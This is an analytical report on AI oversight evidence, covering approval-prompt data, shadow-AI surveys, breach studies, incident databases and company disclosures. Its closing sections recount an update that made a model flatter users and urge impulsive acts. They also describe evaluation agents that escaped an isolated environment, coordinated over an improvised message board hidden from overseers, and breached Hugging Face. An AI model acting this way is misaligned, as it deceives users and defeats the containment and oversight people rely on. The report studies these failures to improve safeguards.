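The duty to follow a published framework gives outsiders something more concrete to check. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on the danger of losing control of a model. Forlini reports this as a possible violation of SB 53, and it remains an allegation. The group could compare OpenAI's written commitments with what the company had published, a check that outsiders cannot make under New York's hiring law when an employer posts nothing.

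Enforcing companies' own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to publishing a detailed risk assessment before every release can break the law by publishing one late. It is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise only to "consider" the risks. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements in public documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It describes the more ambitious goals in its safety roadmap as public goals "rather than being hard commitments".

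## Surveys and usage data on how people use AI at work

An employer's rules for using AI depend on staff knowing the rules and using the approved tools. Approval prompts depend on people reading what they approve. Researchers can check whether people do these things by examining software records or by asking them. Records show what users did, but rarely why, and usually cover only one company's product. Surveys cover many tools and workplaces, but people may misremember or hide what they did.

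### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

The most detailed records come from Claude Code, which as of February 2026 asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published that month, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

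Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users' oversight may even have improved, because they have learned when to intervene.

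The same figures could also reflect a loss of vigilance. A user who has switched off the prompts has to interrupt to make corrections they could once have made at a prompt, so interruptions would rise even if the user paid less attention overall. The Decoder also notes that experienced users' increase in interventions is small relative to the extra freedom they grant. They leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

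The most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because users had all the help they needed. A few of the corrections may have stopped something dangerous, but most interruptions look like ordinary management of the work. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often users catch dangerous actions.

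The comparison is also between different people. The approval figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

People can reasonably intervene less when a system improves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But an agent can complete a task and still delete a file it should have left alone.

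People seem to be least involved in AI agents' work when the tasks are most complex. Anthropic analysed actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and found that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

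Claude Code makes up for some of this by asking questions. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. This helps when an agent is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong, because it is then unlikely to ask.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells the agent that such a rule would slow down, but its argument is still fairly strong, since testers in its later experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. However, that experiment shows only that approval prompts work badly. Neither study measured how many dangerous actions experienced users catch by watching the agent, and watching may work less well outside programming. A programmer can run code to see whether it works,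 but checking a legal or medical answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This suggests that people are more selective when deciding about a whole task than about one command among hundreds. However, many users probably rejected a plan because they wanted something different rather than because it was dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that approving a good plan gives little protection if the agent departs from it.

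By June 2026, 49.5% of active users who run Claude Code in a terminal had written a standing rule that lets it run certain commands without asking for permission. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Most of these standing rules allowed more than a narrow task, such as running one project's tests. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs code in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly stricter than the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

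The 97% therefore covers only the prompts users still received. A company could state in its AI policy that the agent asks before it acts, which would be true of the default settings even if many of its programmers had told the agent not to ask.

Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Auto mode uses the classifier instead of prompts. Large business customers had to opt in at first.

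Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have worked differently. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. If it flags harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the auto-mode percentage falls even if auto mode is no safer.

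### Employees who break AI rules

Most workplaces have no public usage data of this kind, so the evidence comes from what employees say. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a University of Melbourne survey, partly funded by the consulting firm KPMG. The survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). It was done before agents spread, so it is mainly about chatbots and similar tools.

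Among employees who used AI for work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided. Two in five employees said their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five did not know whether it had one.

Nearly half of the employees who used AI (48%) had put company information, such as sales figures or customer data, into a public AI tool, if only rarely, and about a third had done so at least sometimes. More than half (56%) had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed, so some of the rule-breaking was probably accidental. But 57% had concealed their use of AI or presented its output as their own, which suggests that some rule-breaking was deliberate, or at least that employees preferred not to discuss their use of AI.

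Carelessness with AI's output was just as common. Two thirds had relied on its answers without evaluating them, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI. The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues think people may still have understated their misuse.

The most striking result concerns the rules themselves. The share of employees who had uploaded company information was highest where the employer had banned generative AI:

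| Employer's policy on generative AI, as the employee understood it | Uploaded company information to a public AI tool |
|---|---|
| Ban | 67% |
| Policy that guides use | 56% |
| Not sure | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

Gillespie and colleagues take this as a sign that bans may be ineffective, but the figures do not establish that because they exclude employees who do not use AI, including anyone who stopped because of a ban.

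Suppose two firms have 100 employees each. At the firm without a ban, 60 people use AI and a third of them, 20, upload company data. At the firm with a ban, only 24 use AI and two thirds of them, 16, upload company data. The share of AI users who upload data is twice as high under the ban, but fewer people do it. Rules seem to deter some employees. In the survey, 27% never used AI at work, and 14% of those, or about 4% of all employees, said one reason was that the tools were not approved or allowed.

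Employers may also have introduced bans because their staff had already leaked data, or because they hold more sensitive information than other employers. The survey shows that many people break the rules where rules exist, but it cannot show how many would have uploaded data without them.

Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report careless or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), and a difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. But trained employees were also more likely to check the AI's work and think about its limits most of the time (53% against 40%). Both differences were small in statistical terms. They are consistent with the experiments in which training and confidence with technology did not make reviewers immune to an AI's mistakes.

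In a statistical model of who engages critically with AI, knowledge of AI was the strongest predictor. An employer's governance practices were associated with greater critical engagement, but less strongly. People who trusted AI more tended to engage with it less critically, so a company that reassures its staff about an approved tool could make them check it less.

### Estimates of unapproved AI use

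Newer surveys disagree widely about how common unapproved AI use is. They include surveys by the news site Cybernews (reported by MarketingProfs), the computer maker Lenovo (reported in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*), and the careers site Resume Now (reported in HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*).

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
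|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 US workers | Use of AI tools the employer had not approved | 59% |
| Lenovo, December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries | Use of AI outside the IT department's control | 20% to 33% |
| Resume Now, May 2026 | 1,020 workers | Use of AI tools that workers had found for themselves | 76% |

Much of the difference between the three figures probably comes from the surveys asking different questions. Someone who finds a tool for themselves has not necessarily broken a rule, and 41% of Resume Now's respondents said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance. Lenovo also surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000 employees, which are more likely to provide their own tools. Because the questions and samples differ, the figures cannot be read as a trend.

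Employees often use their own AI tools when their employer doesn't provide any. Fortune (2025) reports on an MIT study in which only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees at over 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work. The study was small, with interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. A company could also count towards the 90% even if only some of its staff used such tools.

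Managers do not reliably enforce the rules either. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about their use of unapproved tools and supported it. According to *Lurking in the shadows* in the Journal of Accountancy, 93% of executives and senior managers used such tools themselves. When managers support the use of unapproved tools, most employees will follow their manager rather than the written policy, and better training on the policy would do little to change that.

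### How quickly organisations could stop an AI system

Human oversight also requires that somebody can stop the system. ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, surveyed more than 3,400 of them in its 2026 poll. Of these, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer (ISACA, 2026).

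An hour is a long time for software that can finish a task in under a minute. The one-hour figure is also only an estimate, because just 12% of respondents to ISACA's survey said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down AI systems and tested it regularly. At least 20% of respondents must therefore have expected to stop a system within an hour without a regularly tested procedure.

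The 56% may include people whose organisations could stop a system, because an auditor may not know what the engineers could do in an emergency. But the respondents are the people who check whether safeguards work, and in ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% also did not know whether a documented shutdown process existed.

In the same poll, only 36% of respondents said that humans approve most AI actions before they happen, and 20% did not know what form oversight took. The 36% figure is evidence only that an approval step exists, not of how carefully people review each action. Users of Claude Code, which also had an approval step, approved nearly everything.

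18% of respondents said their organisation required staff to disclose AI use and enforced the rule, while 20% said it had such a rule but did not enforce it consistently. Without consistent enforcement, employees like those in the Melbourne survey can easily hide their use.

### Unapproved AI in IBM's breach study

Companies and journalists most often quote figures from IBM's annual study of data breaches. The research firm Ponemon Institute collects the data, and IBM sponsors the study and analyses the results. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026).

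ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full report, puts the share of organisations that had security incidents involving unapproved AI at 43%, up from 20% a year earlier. The share with a finished AI policy fell from 37% to 32%, and the share with no policy fell from 41% to 35%, while the share still writing one rose from 22% to 33%. Some of the organisations still writing a policy may have been replacing an old one, which would be a better sign than having none.

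Several controls were also less common than a year earlier. The share that required strict approval before deploying AI fell from 45% to 38%, and the share that trained employees on AI risks fell from 36% to 30%.

It is tempting to conclude that organisations had breaches because they lacked policies. The study cannot support this, because it contains no organisations that avoided a breach. Let *q* be the share of all organisations, breached or not, that have a finished policy. The risk of a breach with a policy, relative to the risk without one, is then:

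relative risk = (0.32 ÷ q) ÷ (0.68 ÷ (1 − q))

IBM's data don't show whether organisations with a policy have a lower risk, because that depends on what share of all organisations have one. If 50% do, organisations with a policy have about half the risk of those without (a relative risk of 0.47). If 32% do, the risk is the same with or without one (a relative risk of 1). If only 20% do, the risk is almost twice as high with a policy.

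Borrowing *q* from another survey does not give a reliable estimate. In ISACA's poll, 38% reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy, which gives a relative risk of about 0.77 and makes policies look protective. The previous year's figures, 28% from ISACA and 37% from IBM, give a relative risk of about 1.5, which makes policies look harmful. The effect of a policy surely did not reverse within a year. The two surveys reach different organisations and define a policy differently, and policies became more common in ISACA's poll but less common in IBM's. Even a reliable value of *q* would not isolate the effect of policies, because organisations that write them probably take more care over security in general.

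The jump from 20% to 43% needs similar caution. IBM first studied unapproved AI in its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), so there are only two data points, and Ponemon recruits a new sample each year. Sources also describe the figure differently. IBM (2025) wrote of organisations with a breach "due to" unapproved AI, whereas ComplexDiscovery writes of incidents "involving" it, which could include cases where it played a minor part. Cybersecurity Dive treats the 43% as a share of incidents rather than of organisations. A real increase is plausible because more people now use AI at work, but its size is uncertain.

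The sample is not random, and the researchers think it leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. IBM and ISACA also have commercial interests. IBM sells products for controlling access and encrypting data, which are among the controls its report associates with cheaper breaches, and ISACA sells AI courses and credentials. Neither has a reason to play down the problem, though their figures may still be accurate.

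Organisations can also report only the unapproved AI use they find. ComplexDiscovery recommends looking for it in network traffic, sign-on records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Only 29% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34%. If more of them audited for it, the reported figure could rise even while employees were using fewer unapproved tools.

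## What incident databases show

Unlike IBM's study, which covers only data breaches, public incident databases cover AI harms of every kind, including those that the organisation responsible never noticed or chose not to disclose. Researchers have used them to ask whether AI is becoming more dangerous and which safeguards were in place when a system failed. Both questions are hard to answer from these databases because nearly all the cases come from news reports.

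### How the databases collect cases

Stanford HAI's annual report relies on two databases. One is the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough for the case to count. They combine reports about the same event into one entry. Stanford HAI notes that this process produces good records but is slow and favours prominent cases and English-language media.

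The other is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies on software. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories, check each label against individual articles, and merge similar events. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

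The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. It held about 1,200 incidents in total in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), and 1,597 by 27 July 2026, when Chincholikar and Chawla copied it for *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (2026).

The OECD's monitor collects far more incidents, averaging 326 a month over the six months to January 2026, or about 3,900 a year at that pace. By 5 December 2026 it listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in total.

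The two databases overlap only partly. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged them with a third database and counted 9,001 separate incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor.

### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

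The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and editors recorded the same share of harms, harm per use fell by 22%. If use grew by only 20%, harm per use rose by 29%. The Stanford transparency index found that developers publish few figures on how much people use their models, so the count is compatible with either result.

The share of harms that editors record can also change. TIME attributes part of the rise to increased media coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups reports into 14 themes and finds that some gain coverage while others lose it. Editors at the AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledge that heavy reporting of deepfake scams affects which cases they add.

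One way to correct for press interest is to compare incidents with all news about AI. The OECD (2026) reported in a conference presentation that the rate of incidents is stable by this measure, and it now says on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. But the amount of AI news is a poor substitute for the amount of AI use, because the share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' profits.

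Databases also differ in what they count as an incident. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, while the OECD labels hazards separately. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page showed a newly added case from 2022, in which a Kansas police lieutenant used licence-plate-reading cameras to track his estranged wife. Additions like this raise the totals for past years. The cameras also seem to have worked as designed, so a database limited to malfunctions would exclude the case.

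The OECD replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older cases to match. It also warns that its software is likely to treat articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event. A lawsuit that stays in the news for months could therefore count several times, while a fault that affects a million people may count once. There is no agreed way to count a failure that recurs or spreads across many users, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem.

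Surveys of organisations do not rely on news coverage, but organisations must notice their incidents and admit to them. In a McKinsey survey reported by Stanford HAI, the share of organisations that said they had experienced AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

Safeguards act on the rate of harm, so the total number of incidents cannot show whether they are getting better or worse.

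### The study of 480 incidents

Databases might still show which safeguards organisations had when their systems failed. To find out, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database. They kept relevant incidents from 2020 onwards and removed cases such as scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents.

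Software then searched the news reports and the database's own fields for signs of nine provisions, two from the EU AI Act, five from the NIST framework, and two from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. For example, it counted words about recalls or shutdowns as evidence that an organisation had withdrawn its system.

In 77.1% of the incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. It also found no evidence of a report to the authorities in 82.9% of the incidents that seemed to require one under Article 73. Organisations discovered only 24 of the 480 failures through internal monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings revealed the rest.

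The paper's most striking result compares these two groups. The percentages imply the following counts:

| How the failure came to light | Incidents | Coded as fully or partly compliant with Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal monitoring | 24 | 21 (87.5%) |
| Outsiders | 456 | 24 (5.3%) |

Mumtaz and colleagues describe this as a 17-fold difference and suggest that organisations make internal monitoring their first priority. They reasonably warn that the 24 incidents may come from organisations that are generally better run.

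A more basic problem is that the study partly measures the same thing twice. To decide whether an organisation complied with Article 72, the software looked for keywords about monitoring and at how the failure was discovered. An incident discovered through internal monitoring therefore started with evidence of compliance that the other 456 lacked. The paper does not explain how the two signals were weighted, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap would remain without the overlap.

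The paper's statistical test shows that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it cannot rule out that the coding produced the difference. A second comparison, using the NIST framework, found a smaller gap (95.8% against 58.1%), but it is not independent confirmation because it also counts evidence of monitoring.

Keyword searching is also a crude way to code news reports. If a company promises after an incident to monitor its chatbot more closely, the software could record the promise as a system that already existed. An article about the victim may not mention a monitoring system that did exist. Mumtaz and colleagues have not yet compared the software's coding with experts' judgements.

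News reports are least reliable as evidence about data-protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data. The study found evidence of an assessment in only 0.4% of incidents, but journalists rarely have a reason to mention one. The percentage also appears to be a share of all 480 incidents, although the study treats only 219 as falling under the GDPR.

Calling organisations "non-compliant" with the AI Act is misleading, because its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Many of the incidents also happened outside the EU or involved systems that the Act does not class as high-risk. The study can at most show whether organisations were doing what the Act will later require of some of them.

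Organisations may detect more of their own failures than the 5% figure suggests, because reporters seldom hear about faults that a company finds and fixes quietly. Suppose organisations detect 600 of 1,000 failures and outsiders detect the other 400. If 1% of the first group and 30% of the second reach the news, a database will contain 6 internally detected failures and 120 others. Internal detection will then appear to account for just under 5% of failures, when the true figure is 60%. In the analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, which did not depend on news stories, automated monitors reported about 62% of incidents.

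Two findings hold despite these objections. Outsiders revealed nearly all the failures in the sample, so people with no duty to look for failures do much of the detection that the public can see. The published accounts also rarely include enough information to tell whether an organisation was monitoring its system.

Third, the table suggests that organisations that monitored their systems often still failed to find the problem first, though the paper does not discuss this. If the coding is roughly right, outsiders discovered 24 of the 45 incidents with some evidence of monitoring. But the study cannot show whether monitoring prevents harm, because it contains only cases where harm occurred or nearly did.

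### How organisations respond

Organisations often act once a failure is public. Mumtaz and colleagues found signs in 57.5% of the 480 incidents that someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system, typically after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examined responses to incidents in more detail. The researchers took 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, and used a language model to extract the reported responses from one news article per entry. They could classify 6,893 of the entries.

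They started with MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, and found that it left out much of what people do after an incident. They added four categories: corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial and market measures, and avoidance and denial. In each database, more than three quarters of the classified entries included at least one response from the new categories.

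An organisation that plans only for the measures on the original list may therefore be unprepared for what usually follows an incident. The study does not show which responses work, because Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what the media reported, including announced commitments, and did not check whether anyone carried them out. They argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying the information that regulators and courts need. This is plausible, but they drew it from theories of accidents and crisis communication and did not test it on their data.

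### Incidents in company filings

Researchers would depend less on the press if companies reported their own incidents. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether AI incidents appear in these companies' filings. They matched 307 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies, then searched each company's main filings from the 12 months after each incident.

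| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A specific description of the incident | 4 |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| Only general language about the same type of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Two of the four specific descriptions involved large sums. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring item linked to its self-driving unit, Cruise. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

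The general language was often only loosely relevant. It covered both the technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. An investor could read that a company's AI might produce inaccurate results and not learn that it had already done so.

The finding that specific disclosures are rare seems reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without a disclosure and found none that they had missed. When they rechecked the three cases with only a legal consequence, they decided that one did describe the incident, which would raise the count from four to five.

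These figures do not show that companies broke the law. No general US rule required them to report AI incidents to investors. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307 incidents, and both are so large that most single failures would hardly affect their finances. Companies may also have discussed incidents on their own websites, which the study did not search.

Allmendinger and colleagues used an easier test, checking only whether a company's filings mentioned the same type of risk. In half of the 1,901 incidents they matched to filings, the company had mentioned it neither before the incident nor in its next filing. That share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026 as more companies warned about what AI might do. But companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

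Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes involving driver-assistance software, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this difference to who bears the cost. A crash can lead to a lawsuit or a recall, but no single person can easily sue over damage to public debate. This is an interpretation, because they could not observe the costs themselves. It fits the few incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla found in filings, since most of those incidents had financial or legal consequences.

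### What databases would need to compare safeguards

A useful comparison of safeguards would require several kinds of information that news reports seldom contain, including exposure, or how much people use a system. Exposure is easiest to measure for self-driving cars, because California has records of the miles they drive autonomously. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses those miles to turn incident counts into rates. It also adjusts for delays in reporting and uses Google search trends to separate real changes in risk from bursts of public attention. For deepfakes, it has to estimate use from the popularity of software projects on GitHub, which is a much weaker guide.

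*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) takes a less demanding approach, estimating separately whether a harm is increasing and whether use of the relevant systems is increasing. It applies this to chatbots and self-harm. Methods like these could show whether a harm is becoming more or less common per use, but they could show whether a safeguard was responsible only if the database also recorded which safeguards each organisation had.

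For each incident, investigators would need to record whether a safeguard existed, whether people followed it, and which version of the system was running. Otherwise, a case where a reviewer ignored a warning looks the same as one with no reviewer.

Databases would also need more reports of near misses, which are the main evidence that a safeguard works. The AI Incident Database accepts them, but its editors usually learn of near misses only if somebody makes them public. Companies already have some of the missing evidence in user complaints and bug reports. According to a post on the AI Incident Database's blog, companies are reluctant to write detailed, honest accounts of failures because lawyers could use them in court. Confidential reporting might help. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields showing that confidential or non-punitive channels can strongly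 affect how many incidents people report.

The last requirement, which IBM's breach study also lacked, is a comparison group of similar deployments in which nobody was harmed. Suppose a database contains 100 incidents involving hospital AI tools, and the hospital had assigned a reviewer in 60 of them. Review may look ineffective. But suppose researchers also sample 100 similar deployments without an incident and find that 80 had a reviewer. They can then compare the odds of having a reviewer in the two groups:

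odds ratio = (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (80 ÷ 20) = 0.375

A ratio below 1 means deployments with a reviewer were less likely to have an incident. If only 40 of the deployments without incidents had a reviewer, the ratio would be 2.25 and review would be associated with more incidents. Researchers would need only a fair sample of the deployments without incidents, not a complete list of all deployments.

Even then, hospitals that assign reviewers may be more careful in other ways, or may use riskier tools. Comparing the same organisations before and after a new rule would account for some of these differences. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where fewer people were injured once a rule made mining companies include safety records in their financial reports. A similar study of AI would need a consistent count of harms that does not depend on press coverage. The serious-incident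 reports that the EU AI Act requires could eventually provide one, but they will go to the authorities, and the Act does not require providers to inform the public.

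## Investigated incidents at AI developers and testers

An investigation can establish what news reports usually leave open, such as who saw a warning and why they carried on. It can also explain how a safeguard failed in a particular case. Investigations can't show how often safeguards fail, because organisations mostly investigate failures too large to ignore and usually have nothing to investigate when a reviewer quietly blocks a bad release.

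The most detailed recent accounts come from the organisations that made the mistakes. These accounts draw on logs and internal decisions that outsiders rarely see and include some embarrassing admissions, but each organisation chose which of its decisions to explain.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered its users, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million. OpenAI did not identify anybody who came to harm, so the update may have been a hazard rather than an incident in the OECD's terms.

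OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and adjusting the models to favour responses that score higher. For this update, it added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, though users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This change and several others had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

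The company ran four kinds of check before the launch. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm that malicious users might do. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off.

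None of the tests that an update had to pass before launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published policy on how its models should behave explicitly discourages flattery. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. The staff who tried the model were not specifically looking for flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

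OpenAI then had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease. It launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it measured whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on whether users liked its answers. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well. Mitchell and colleagues worry that training AI agents on users' approval could similarly produce output that users approve too easily.

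The testers came closest to catching the problem. They noticed that something was wrong but could not say exactly what, and OpenAI launched the update anyway. Judging that decision without hindsight requires knowing how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine. OpenAI does not report this, though it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. Their unease carried little information if they had felt it about every update, but if this was the first time, ignoring it was a much worse mistake.

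OpenAI responded quickly after the release. By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had made it clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring and the ability to reverse the update limited the exposure to about five days.

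OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user ratings are good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement. It had expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and the release notes included too little detail about the changes. It now intends to publish the known limitations of smaller updates too. OpenAI made these promises within days of withdrawing the update, so its account cannot show whether it kept them.

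### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI used an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents got out of a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. They accessed five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

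The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 describes several earlier points at which staff saw signs of trouble:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
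| 5–6 July | After a software service failed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it | They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about |
| 7 July | The fixes were in place | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
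| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials | They stopped the evaluations, contacted Hugging Face and established the link |

The advice on 27 June is the hardest decision to understand, because the responders already knew that the agents were communicating in an unintended way. The report does not give their reasons. A plausible explanation is that activity resembling an attack seems normal during a hacking evaluation, so the responders may have taken an alert that would have caused alarm elsewhere in the company as a sign that the test was working.

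The response on 5 and 6 July was more forceful but still incomplete. OpenAI closed the routes that the agents had used and told the software's developer about the flaw, but it did not address why its models were behaving like intruders. By 8 July, one day after the evaluations resumed, agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the first message board was available, so they may have learned to look for one.

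### Why leaders did not see a pattern

Responders had identified the message board on 27 June but, according to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that it existed or why the agents' communication mattered. The information had not reached the people who could have connected the events.

OpenAI's main explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents. The security team handles compromised servers, while alignment researchers, who try to make models act as their developers intend, handle models that cooperate to get around a restriction. Each group could deal with the part it recognised and reasonably consider its job done.

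A simple calculation shows how much can be lost this way. Suppose that staff start with odds of 1 to 20 that something is seriously wrong, and that each warning is four times as likely to appear if it is. If the warnings are independent, the odds are:

odds after the warnings = starting odds × 4 × 4 × ... (once for each warning)

Someone who sees one warning puts the odds at 4 to 20 (about 17%) and might well let the work continue, while someone who sees all three puts them at 64 to 20 (about 76%) and would stop it. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how three separate teams can each make a defensible decision to continue when anyone who had seen all three warnings would not.

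OpenAI's planned changes suggest that it lacked rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who decides whether to pause or restart an evaluation. It is now defining these rules. The report does not name who approved the restart on 7 July.

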